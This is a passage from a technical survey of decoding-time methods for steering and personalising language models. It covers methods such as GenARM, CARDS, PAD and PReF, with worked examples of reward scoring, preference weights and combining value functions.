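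Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to train the reward model on fragments too. They cut both answers in a comparison to the same length and label the opening of the preferred answer as the better one, so nobody has to judge half a sentence. Some of these labels are wrong, because a bad answer can open well, but the errors average out. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the scores satisfy

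$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(s_1) - r(s_2))}} = P(\text{an answer that begins with } s_1 \text{ beats one that begins with } s_2)$$

Such a score resembles a value function, except that the endings come from the preference data instead of the base model. The operator can therefore use the same scorer with several base models, but its scores may not accurately reflect how a particular model would finish an answer. A new user needs a reward model with some additional training on fragments. For a summarisation task, this training took about two hours on four graphics processors.

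On that task, the average reward, measured by a separate reward model, was 2.36 with the new scorer, 1.57 with ARGS and −0.11 without steering. On HH-RLHF, the averages were −0.88 with the new scorer and −0.97 with ARGS. These averages are over 100 samples, with standard errors of about 0.2, so only the improvement on summaries is clear.

### Completing the answer first

Another solution is to give the reward model a longer text. For each candidate token, a language model continues the answer, and the reward model scores the result. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) use this lookahead in *DeAL*. They point out that many qualities are impossible to judge from a fragment, such as whether a reply is harmless and under ten words. If $c$ is the continuation after token $a$, the score is

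$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(s \oplus a \mid x) + \beta\, r(x, s \oplus a \oplus c)$$

In experiments on keywords and summaries, the base model generated 32 tokens ahead, taking the most probable token each time. The scorer can be any program that reads text, so the operator doesn't need to train anything if a user's preference can be written as a rule, such as a maximum length.

Huang and colleagues tested a ten-word limit on summaries of 176 news articles:

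| Falcon-7B-Instruct | Summaries within ten words | Summaries faithful to the article |
|---|---|---|
| Limit stated in the prompt | 16% | 79% |
| Lookahead only | 44% | 48% |
| Both | 73% | 72% |

Lookahead can choose only among the base model's five most probable tokens, which rarely led to a good short summary when the prompt did not state the length limit. Stating the limit improved these candidates, so prompting and lookahead personalised the output better together than separately.

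In the same paper, Huang and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, each with 125 million parameters, and compared their effects when steering MPT-7B-Instruct. Human annotators found 33% of the unsteered answers helpful. A prompt asking for friendly and responsible answers raised this to 60%, and the helpfulness reward model raised it to 77%. The harmlessness reward model lowered it to 23%, but raised the share of harmless replies to malicious questions from 43% to 100%. The helpfulness reward model lowered that share to 20%.

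Transfer Q uses a tuned model to write the continuations. In the direct version, this model must already be tuned for the target reward, which is rarely the case for a new user. The indirect version starts from a model tuned for some other reward $r'$, such as general helpfulness, and corrects for the difference. If the tuned model is ideal for $r'$ at steering strength β, the ideal distribution for the user's reward $r$ is

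$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta (r(x,y) - r'(x,y))}$$

Answers gain weight if the user likes them more than $r'$ would indicate, and lose weight otherwise. An operator could take a publicly available tuned model and train only the user's reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a change of taste by altering their reward models, and found that the indirect version earned more reward than the direct one. However, the tuned model also supplies the candidate tokens, so the text effectively comes from it rather than from the original base model.

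Looking far enough ahead takes a lot of time. Xu and colleagues continued each of Transfer Q's ten candidates for only 20 tokens, and Transfer Q still took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with about 8 seconds for ARGS. After those 20 tokens, the reward model is often still scoring an unfinished answer. This may be why Transfer Q lost to DPO in 64% of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues had reported that it won or tied at least 70% of the time.

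### Choosing among whole answers or segments

Best-of-N generates N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so it never has to score an unfinished answer. Any ordinary reward model works without further training, and the operator doesn't need access to the base model's next-token probabilities. But at least one of the N answers has to happen to be suitable. If a user wants two-sentence replies and the base model writes them only 1% of the time, 16 answers have a 15% chance of including one.

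Rejection sampling also judges complete answers but has an adjustable steering strength. The base model writes one answer at a time, and the software accepts it with probability

$$e^{\beta (r(x,y) - r_{\max})}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If the software rejects the answer, the base model tries again. The accepted answers follow the ideal distribution $\pi^*$ exactly, and nobody has to compute the sum $Z$. In the earlier example of a user who likes brevity, the long, medium and short answers had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the software would accept 14% of the long answers, 37% of the medium ones and all the short ones. This gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, as in the table there. It would take an average of 3.4 attempts at β = 1 and 8.6 at β = 3. With real answers, the highest possible reward is usually unknown, and unusual tastes can require a huge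 number of attempts.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (CARDS; Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) discards less text by accepting or rejecting one segment at a time. A segment ends when the base model becomes uncertain about the next token, which often happens at the start of a new phrase or idea, or when it reaches a maximum length, for example 32 tokens. An ordinary reward model then gives the text so far a score $r$. CARDS keeps the segment if $r$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise keeps it with probability $e^{\beta(r - \tau)}$. The threshold rises during the answer because longer fragments tend to receive higher rewards. A new user needs only a reward model, but the operator has to choose a target reward that suits that model's scale.

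CARDS works only if the reward model can judge an answer at these breaks. As *TreeBoN* (2024) points out, CARDS assumes that a high-reward opening made of complete segments will lead to a high-reward full answer. Li and colleagues found on HH-RLHF that rewards at these breaks correlated closely with those of the full answers, and more closely than under the alternatives they tested. In Xu and colleagues' tests on answers of up to 128 tokens, CARDS won 38% of comparisons with DPO, while ARGS won 24%. Reward models may therefore judge whole phrases better than single added tokens.

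### Autoregressive reward models

Xu and colleagues designed a reward model that scores individual tokens from the start. Their method, GenARM, uses an ordinary language model $\pi_r$ as the scorer. The reward of an answer is the logarithm of the probability that $\pi_r$ gives it, which is a sum over its tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. If $\pi_r$ gives the three tokens of "Unplug it." probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer's reward is $\log 0.36$, or about −1.02.

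The training data are ordinary comparisons between complete answers. The loss for a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ is the Bradley-Terry loss with a constant $c$, which sets the scale of the rewards:

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

Nobody labels individual tokens, so the model has to learn from many comparisons which tokens tend to make one reply preferred over another. After training on harmlessness data, Xu and colleagues' scorer gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" in one reply about dealing with disagreement, and low rewards to "ignore" and "cruel" in another.

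To write an answer, the software multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\, \pi_r(a \mid s)^{\beta}$$

A single pass through $\pi_r$ scores every token in the vocabulary, so candidates don't need to be tested separately. However, $\pi_r$ and the base model must have the same vocabulary. A new user needs one training run on their comparisons, or one for each preference dimension, as Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *PARM*. Training took about 4% longer than for an ordinary reward model of similar size. Training doesn't involve the base model, so the same scorer can steer several base models.

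Xu and colleagues compared four steering methods with DPO on 300 HH-RLHF prompts, using 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-4 as judge:

| Method | Won against DPO | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24% | 5% | 71% |
| Transfer Q (20-token lookahead) | 31% | 5% | 64% |
| CARDS | 38% | 8% | 54% |
| GenARM | 48% | 7% | 45% |

GenARM's lead over DPO is too small to be meaningful with 300 prompts, but its lead over the other steering methods is clear. It also beat each of them in direct comparisons.

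A small GenARM scorer can steer a much larger base model. Xu and colleagues trained a scorer with 7 billion parameters and used it to steer Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, GenARM gave the largest model more than 70% of the improvement in win rate that DPO training would have provided. They measured win rates against the unsteered 7-billion-parameter model.

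The comparison with Best-of-16 is less settled. GenARM won the direct comparisons at all three sizes. When each method was compared with GPT-4 instead, GenARM had the higher win rate before an adjustment for answer length, but Best-of-16 had the higher win rate after it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the adjustment, which favoured Best-of-16 because its answers were much shorter than GPT-4's.

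### Whole answers and single tokens

Xu and colleagues prove that writing rewards as log probabilities does not limit which preferences GenARM can represent. For any reward $r$, they define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{z} e^{r(x,z)}}$$

where the sum covers all possible answers $z$. The logarithm of this probability differs from $r(x,y)$ only by an amount that is the same for every answer to the prompt, which affects neither the predicted choices nor the ideal distribution $\pi^*$. They conclude that an autoregressive reward model can steer a base model to any distribution that an ordinary reward model can.

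This conclusion holds if the software weights complete answers. GenARM instead rescales the probabilities after every token, which generally gives a different distribution. Suppose that an answer has two tokens, and that the base model and the scorer have identical probabilities. Both choose a first token of a or b with equal probability. After a, both split 50/50 between two endings. After b, they split 90/10. With β = 1, the results are:

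| Answer | Base model | Weighting whole answers | Weighting token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, first ending | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| a, second ending | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| b, likely ending | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| b, unlikely ending | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total for b | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The likely ending after b gives the answer with the highest reward, so whole-answer weighting chooses b more often than a. GenARM's rule uses only the two models' probabilities at the first step, which are equal for a and b. With β = 2, whole-answer weighting would choose b 74% of the time, and GenARM would choose it 50% of the time.

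The correct rule for a single token has an additional factor:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\, \pi_r(a \mid s)^{\beta}\, F(s \oplus a), \qquad F(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[\pi_r(\text{rest of the answer} \mid s)^{\beta}\right]$$

$F$ measures how much reward is still available after the token. In the example, it is 0.50 after *a* and 0.82 after *b*. The regularised value includes this information, but GenARM's token scores do not. Calculating $F$ exactly would require summing over every possible ending. Rashid and colleagues accept a similar compromise in their method. They show that its token-by-token rule does not match any single ideal distribution over complete answers.

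GenARM's rule would be exact with a different scorer, one for which $\pi_r(a \mid s)^\beta$ is proportional to $\pi^*(a \mid s) / \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)$. This ratio depends on the base model, but GenARM's loss doesn't, so the loss doesn't train the scorer to match it. The theorem therefore shows that GenARM can represent any user's reward, but not that its sampling rule gives the best answers for that reward.

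Xu and colleagues also interpret the token scores in a way that does take the future into account. Under a different model of how people choose, $\log \pi_r$ measures how good a token is if the best possible continuation follows. But this assumes that $\pi_r$ generates the continuation alone, whereas in GenARM both models generate it together.

GenARM's results suggest that the missing factor often does little harm. Because the training comparisons cover whole answers, training on the preferences of a user who likes jokes makes the set-ups more probable as well as the punchlines. But the tests measure only the quality of the finished answers, so they don't show how much leaving out the factor lowers that quality.

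The scorer in the example is identical to the base model, so it adds no new preference, yet steering still changes the 90/10 split after b to about 99/1. GenARM's scorer starts as a language model, so it may also make common wording even more common, regardless of what the user likes. Some of GenARM's measured benefit could come from this effect.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem in their work on integrated value guidance by using two small models, one tuned on the preferences and one not:

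$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(a \mid s)} \right)^{\beta}$$

If tuning changes nothing, the ratio is 1 and the base model's probabilities stay the same. For each new user, the operator has to tune one small model and run both the tuned and untuned versions. In Liu and colleagues' tests on film reviews, the ratio worked well on single tokens, where their trained value function had little effect. They therefore combined the two, using the value function only to choose between chunks of text. Using publicly available Tulu models for the ratio, they raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.5% to 26.5%.

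## Fitting a value function to one user

Most of the methods described need a separate reward model for each new user. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that training on preferences typically takes thousands of comparisons. At half a minute each, 2,000 comparisons would take a person about 17 hours. Separate networks also take a lot of storage, about 16 gigabytes for each one with 8 billion parameters.

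Many researchers therefore split the scorer in two. A shared network, trained on many people's choices, measures features of an answer, such as its brevity or humour. Each user then has a short list of preference weights, which say how much that user cares about each feature. With $J$ features, the reward is

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{u,J}\,\phi_J(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

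To serve another user, the operator replaces $J$ numbers.

### From features to values

The same split works for expected values, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages:

$$V_u(s) = w_u \cdot \psi(s), \qquad \psi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\phi(x,y) \mid s\right]$$

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the entries of $\psi$ successor features. Each one predicts how much of a feature the finished answer will have. An operator can train one value network with $J$ outputs and combine them for any user.

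In the earlier router example, user A wanted instructions without a preamble and user B wanted a friendly tone. Suppose that the two features are directness and friendliness. User A's weights are then 1 and 0, and user B's are 0 and 2. A new user C, who likes directness and cares half as much about friendliness, has weights of 1 and 0.5. With β = 1, the results for C are:

| First token | Base probability | Expected directness | Expected friendliness | Value for C | Probability for C |
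|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| "Unplug" | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "Sure" | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Nobody has to train anything for C. However, the shortcut gives only the expected value, and steering a whole answer correctly requires the regularised value. For small β, that is about

$$V_{\beta,u}(s) \approx w_u \cdot \psi(s) + \frac{\beta}{2}\, w_u^{\top} \Sigma(s)\, w_u$$

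where $\Sigma(s)$ contains the variances and covariances of the features over the base model's possible endings. The successor features alone no longer determine the value. An operator could train the network to predict $\Sigma$ as well, but 20 features would require 210 more outputs.

### PAD: weights from a written description

In *PAD* (personalised alignment at decoding time), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a personalised scorer on successor features. The user gives no comparisons, because the scorer predicts the weights from a description such as "expert and comprehensive".

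The scorer starts as a copy of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues train this copy, $\hat\pi_\theta$, and keep a second, untrained copy, $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for reference. The features of a token are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two copies give it. A token has a positive score if training made it more likely. For a preference $p$ with weights $w_p$, the reward of an answer is proportional to

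$$w_p \cdot \sum_t \log \frac{\hat\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Chen and colleagues put this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and train in two stages. First, they set all the weights to 1 and train the copy of Llama 3 to learn general features. Then they freeze this copy and train only a small added layer, which maps the copy's internal representation of the description to $w_p$. The training data come from three public collections with about 225,000 examples in total, labelled for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness, humour, complexity and verbosity. They turn these labels into descriptions and place them before the instructions.

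To write an answer, the software takes the base model's ten most probable tokens and calculates

$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s) + \beta\, w_p \cdot \log \frac{\hat\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

It then picks the token with the highest score. Chen and colleagues used β = 1. The rule resembles the ratio of a tuned to an untuned model in integrated value guidance, but adds the user's weights. One trained scorer can also steer several base models.

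The effect of the weights is less clear. The formulas treat the log ratio as a vector with one entry per feature, but a language model gives each token only one probability. The paper mentions an added layer with 4,096 outputs but doesn't explain how it produces separate log ratios. With a single ratio, the weight could only make steering stronger or weaker. Any difference between a user who wants humour and one who wants expertise would have to come from the description, which is part of the scorer's prompt. Chen and colleagues report no test that separates the effect of the weights from that of the description.

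### PAD and unseen preferences

Chen and colleagues argue that PAD also works for preferences missing from its training data, because a new user needs only new weights if the features are general enough. This argument has two difficulties.

Successor features describe the text that one policy (a way of choosing tokens) will produce, but the best policy changes with the weights. In the earlier example of a joke, even a large weight for humour would therefore give the comic set-up too low a value. PAD learns its features from preferences instead of from the base model's endings, which should help. But the first stage of training gives every feature the same weight, so the features still reflect a single compromise between the preferences in the data.

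The second difficulty concerns the theorem that Chen and colleagues offer in support. Suppose that the best policy is known for each of several preferences with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and a user arrives with weights $w_{\text{new}}$. The theorem uses a procedure called generalised policy improvement. For each candidate token, it calculates how much reward the new user would get if each of the known policies finished the answer, and it picks the token with the highest result. (As printed, the theorem uses the known users' own values, which would ignore the new user entirely, but the surrounding text shows what it means.) The reward lost compared with the new user's ideal policy is then at most

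$$T\,\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w_{\text{new}} - w_j \rVert$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a token's features, and the last factor is the distance to the nearest known preference.

This limit is too low by a factor of two. The proof compares two users' rewards for the same text, although their policies produce different texts. Suppose a single feature is 1 for casual wording and −1 for formal wording. A known user has a weight of −0.01 on it, and a new user has a weight of 1. The known user's best policy is always formal. Under that policy, the new user loses 2 at every step compared with their own best policy, while the theorem's limit is only about 1.

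The corrected limit is informative only for users whose preferences are fairly close to a known one. For an answer of 128 tokens, with features of size at most 1 and weight vectors of length 1, the total reward lies between −128 and 128, so no policy can lose more than 256. The corrected limit is below 256 only if the distance to the nearest known preference is less than 1, that is, if the angle between the two weight vectors is less than 60 degrees. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a preference at right angles to all the known ones.

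PAD's decoding rule also differs from the theorem's. PAD has one set of features, so it never compares several known policies. It also adds the base model's log probability and considers only ten tokens. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for PAD's outputs, even for a user very close to a known one.

With GPT-4 as judge, PAD beat preference prompting on eight combinations of qualities that included "expert", "informative" and "creative", which were absent from PAD's training. But Llama 3 could already interpret these words, so the result may be due more to its ability in English than to successor features. A preference that is hard to put into words would be a better test.

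### Learning the weights from choices

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that people often can't explain why they prefer one answer to another. But people can still choose between two answers, and the weights can be inferred from their choices. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF (personalisation via reward factorisation), infers them by logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum.

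For each comparison $i$, let $d_i$ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The software finds the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot d_i}\right) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty of strength $\kappa$ on large weights. Because the features are fixed, it has a single minimum, which a computer can find almost instantly.

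Suppose there are two features, brevity and humour, and a new user makes three choices:

| Choice offered | Answer chosen | Difference in brevity | Difference in humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short or long, equally funny | Short | 1 | 0 |
| Funny or serious, equally long | Funny | 0 | 1 |
| Short and serious, or long and funny | Short and serious | 1 | −1 |

With $\kappa = 1$, the fitted weights are 0.69 for brevity and 0.11 for humour. The model gives a 64% probability that the user would make the third choice again. If the user makes each choice three times instead of once, the weights rise to 1.40 and 0.40, and that probability rises to 73%. Without the penalty, the weights would grow without limit, because larger weights would always fit these consistent choices a little better.

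The next-token probabilities depend on β multiplied by the weights, so the penalty also weakens steering for a user who has answered only a few questions. This is useful because more answers give the operator better grounds for moving away from the base model.

*LoRe*, by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), uses the same weighted sum but restricts the weights differently. They must be non-negative and add up to 1, which also stops them from growing without limit. In the example, this rule would give brevity a weight of 1 and humour a weight of 0, although the user chose the funny answer when length was equal. With features on a larger scale, humour would keep some weight. The rule also gives every user the same total weight, however few choices they have made. Because a user who dislikes humour can't have a negative weight for it, another feature must reward seriousness.

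### Choosing the questions

Some questions are more informative than others. PReF picks the next pair of answers by how uncertain the model is about the user's response. It first calculates a matrix from the comparisons so far:

$$H = \kappa I + \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the user's choice in comparison $i$. A comparison adds most to $H$ when the model can't predict its outcome. The uncertainty about a new pair with difference $d$ grows with $d^{\top} H^{-1} d$, which is large if the earlier comparisons provided little information about differences like $d$.

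After the three choices in the example, this quantity is 0.71 for a pair that differs only in brevity, 1.18 for a repeat of the third question, and 1.62 for a choice between a short, funny answer and a long, serious one. The software would therefore present the last pair next. The size of the two features' combined effect is still uncertain because none of the earlier questions varied both in the same direction, even though the user's choice may seem obvious.

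PReF finds the direction in which the weights are most uncertain and steers a language model to write two answers that differ along it, so it doesn't need a ready-made pair of this kind. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen for their uncertainty were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

PReF needs an estimated 10 to 20 questions to fit a new user, and a test with volunteers used 15. On a dataset of simulated users, PReF scored 77% after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. (The paper's text describes these scores as measuring how well the model predicts choices, but the table's caption calls them win rates.) A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF.

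The number of questions needed also depends on the number of features. More features can describe a person in finer detail, but each adds a weight to estimate. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six features.

### Where the shared features come from

A developer could choose the features by hand and train a separate reward model for each. PReF, LoRe and the reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues instead learn the features and the training users' weights together, from comparisons tagged with an anonymous identifier for each person. Nobody has to name the features, but Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label PReF's afterwards, and the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

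The training data should identify which user made each choice. Barreto and colleagues tested a less demanding alternative that trains an ordinary reward model on pooled choices and refits only its last layer to each new user. The refitted model predicted users' choices no better than the pooled model, probably because training on pooled choices had discarded the features on which people disagree.

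Learning the features and weights together is harder than fitting one user. The loss depends on their product, so training can settle on a poor solution. Many solutions are also equivalent, since doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the rewards unchanged. PReF starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Singular value decomposition finds the main patterns in the table, which serve as starting values for the features and weights. Training then refines these values, with a penalty on large weights. Results varied more between training runs when Shenfeld and colleagues left out either the starting values or the penalty.

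This procedure works best when many people judge the same pairs, which is rare in public data. In PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and about 1,500 people from many countries, participants each judged different answers. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate judgements from about 50 users for each prompt. Features learned from these judgements partly reflect how language models simulate differences between people.

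Barreto and colleagues studied how a developer should spend a fixed budget for comparisons. If $m$ people make $n$ comparisons each, the main part of their limit on the gap between training error and error on new users is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}$$

where $W$ is the average variation in the model's error for a single person and $B$ is the variation between people. Extra comparisons from the same people reduce only the first term. Suppose that $W$ is four times as large as $B$ and the developer can afford 1,000 comparisons. Asking 1,000 people once each makes the limit about 40% lower than asking 100 people ten times each. In practice the developer needs some of both, because a single choice reveals little about that person's own weights.

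The experiments used a 2-billion-parameter model and simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs. Accuracy rose with the number of people in the training data. After 10 comparisons from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's choices, and 30 comparisons were enough for it to adapt well. Real people's tastes are less consistent than those of the simulated users, so 30 comparisons may be too few for a real person.

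### Better starting weights

Ordinary fitting learns each new user's weights from scratch. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the starting weights so that a very small adjustment is enough. In each round of training, the software takes some of a user's comparisons and moves the weights one step in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha \nabla L_u(w_0)$$

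Here $w_0$ holds the shared starting weights and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The software then tests $w_u$ on the same user's other comparisons and changes both $w_0$ and the features so that $w_u$ works better. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it can adapt to new ones. Users with high losses count for more in training, so that those with unusual tastes aren't neglected. After training, adapting to a new user takes only one step.

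Cai and colleagues compared this method with several others on people whose choices were not in the training data. Each new user supplied about three conversations in PRISM and 50 comparisons in the second dataset, where people chose between summaries of Reddit posts. Two of the other methods, both from 2024, personalise differently. VPL uses a network to turn a user's past choices into a list of numbers that a shared reward model takes as input. PAL places each user at an ideal point and scores answers by their distance from it.

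| Method | Choices predicted correctly, PRISM | Choices predicted correctly, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Cai and colleagues' method | 64.9% | 69.0% |

All the methods in the table used the same underlying reward model to represent the answers. With a newer reward model, Cai and colleagues' method reached 65.2% and 69.6%.

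The gains from personalisation are small. On PRISM, LoRe did worse than the shared model, probably because three conversations are too few to fit even a short list of weights. With 50 comparisons per user, it did slightly better. Cai and colleagues' method beat the shared model on both datasets, but by only about one percentage point. Its steps on PRISM were very small (α = 0.001), so some of the gain may come from better shared features and starting weights rather than from fitting each user's choices.

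Accuracy varies widely between people. Cai and colleagues' method was 38% accurate, below chance, for the 10% of new PRISM users it predicted worst. Some of this is luck, since each person had few test questions and the group was selected for its poor results. Even so, an operator who looks only at average accuracy would not notice the users whom the scorer serves badly.

### A test with swapped weights

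If fitted weights capture a person's taste, giving that person someone else's weights should make the results worse. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (September 2026) tried this in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit a user, and each personalised scorer picked one. The picks were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference based on the user's own review.

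Swapping users changed the average ROUGE-L by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, including PReF, LoRe, PAL and VPL, while scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.27. Ma and colleagues explain that the base model had already been given a profile of the user, so all 64 explanations were personalised before scoring. Recognising a well-matched explanation then required much the same judgement for every user.

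The result shows that a personalised scorer can improve the output without using anything specific to the person, so improvement alone isn't evidence of personalisation. It doesn't show that preference weights are useless. Nobody stated a preference, because the software derived each user's comparisons from overlap with the user's reference texts, and matching someone's wording is a narrow test of taste. The weights might also matter more if the base model had no profile to read.

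### Users who give little or no feedback

Ma and colleagues' own scorer represents a person by the base model's internal state after reading a summary of that person's history or a few items from it, instead of by preference weights for each user. A new user therefore needs some history but doesn't have to compare answers. A small network with 2.8 million parameters combines that state with the model's internal states for the question and the answer, and outputs a score. To train it, Ma and colleagues had the base model write 64 answers to each prompt and labelled each answer by its overlap with a reference text for that user. In the test above, this scorer picked better explanations than PReF and LoRe did on all three datasets. It can also guide the choice of single tokens when the base model is uncertain, but this recovered only a modest part of the benefit of choosing among 64 complete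 answers.

Another option is to borrow information from similar users. *CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters users by the style of their past writing and trains a small set of extra weights for the language model on each cluster. The original weights stay frozen, but users in different clusters effectively get different language models, so this is only partly a frozen-model method. A new user joins the nearest cluster and benefits from its training immediately.

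Within a cluster, each user has 128 numbers, $w_{u,1}, \dots, w_{u,128}$. At each step, a shared network turns the language model's internal state into 128 features $z_j$, and the software adjusts the score of each leading candidate token:

$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi_{\text{cluster}}(a \mid s) + \beta \sum_{j=1}^{128} U_{a,j}\, w_{u,j}\, z_j(s)$$

The shared table $U$ records how each feature affects each token. For each text the user has written, the cluster's model writes its own version from the same prompt. Training treats the user's text as the preferred one, so the user doesn't have to compare any answers. Because the prompt is the same, the comparison depends more on style than on topic. However, the preferred text is always written by a human and the other by a machine, so the 128 numbers may partly encode this difference, which is the same for every user.

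On a task of writing news headlines in a user's style, CARD needed only about five past examples to reach a ROUGE-1 score (a measure of overlap in single words) of about 0.216, compared with 0.146 without personalisation. The score peaked at about 0.219 with ten examples. When Song and colleagues removed the 128 numbers, CARD's usual score of 0.218 fell to 0.148. Removing the cluster training lowered it only to 0.207. Human judges saw more benefit from cluster training, rating it alone well above the unpersonalised model. On one task, using a long history of a user's texts lowered the score, perhaps because older texts were less relevant.

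Past writing is one kind of implicit signal, which is evidence of taste that a person gives without being asked. Drift (Kim et al., 2025) also uses implicit preferences to steer a language model without retraining it. Implicit signals require no extra work from the user, but behaviour and preference can differ. A person who writes long, hurried emails may still want short, careful answers.

T-POP, another method from 2025, collects explicit feedback during use. According to Ma and colleagues, it asks the user to choose between two answers and treats deciding which pairs to show as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler must choose between the machine that has paid best so far and another that might pay more. Similarly, a system that shows only answers it expects the user to like learns slowly, while one that keeps testing unusual answers is annoying to use. PReF's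 formula for uncertainty comes from research on the same problem, but PReF asks its questions before personalisation begins. Asking during use spreads the user's effort over time and lets the weights adapt if the user's tastes change.

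## Combining several value functions for mixed preferences

Once an operator knows a user's preference weights, the scores for the different dimensions have to become one number per token. Suppose that a user cares 70% about brevity and 30% about warmth, and that the operator already has a separate value network for each. The simplest approach is to run both networks on every candidate token and add 0.7 times the brevity value to 0.3 times the warmth value. For the earlier question about restarting a router, with β = 3, the results might be:

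| First token | Base probability | Brevity value | Warmth value | Probability, 70% brevity and 30% warmth | Probability, 30% brevity and 70% warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| "Unplug" | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| "Sure" | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

To serve a user with the opposite priorities, the operator swaps the two scorers' weights. The operator could also add a humour scorer later without changing the other two.

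### Adding expected values

The weighted sum is exact for expected values, as it is for the successor features described earlier. Han and colleagues rely on this to serve mixed preferences with value augmented sampling. They point out that the value networks can be trained separately, since the operator combines them only while the base model is generating text.

One test of combining value functions used one-sentence summaries and three equally weighted rewards. These measured whether the source supported everything in the summary, whether the summary covered the main ideas, and whether it was concise. Value augmented sampling raised all three and beat two methods that retrain the model. The first, multi-objective PPO, trains on the sum of the rewards. It kept switching between them, and although it reached a reasonable balance midway through training, it ended up favouring a single reward.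 The second, Rewarded Soups, trains one model per reward and averages the models' weights.

Han and colleagues published these results as a chart without exact numbers. They tested only equal weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether a user who asked for 70% conciseness would get a different summary from one who asked for 30%. The three qualities are also fairly compatible, whereas mixed preferences are hardest to serve when the qualities conflict.

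### Why regularised values do not add

Regularised values, which account for later steering, can't simply be added. Suppose β = 1, brevity and warmth each have a weight of 1, and there are two openings, each with two equally likely endings. Opening A leads either to a brief, cold answer or to a long, warm one. Opening B leads either to a brief, warm answer or to a long, cold one.

| | Opening A | Opening B |
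|---|---|---|
| Rewards of the two endings (brevity, warmth) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (0, 0) |
| Sum of the expected values | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum of the regularised values | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Correct regularised value of the combined reward | 1.00 | 1.43 |

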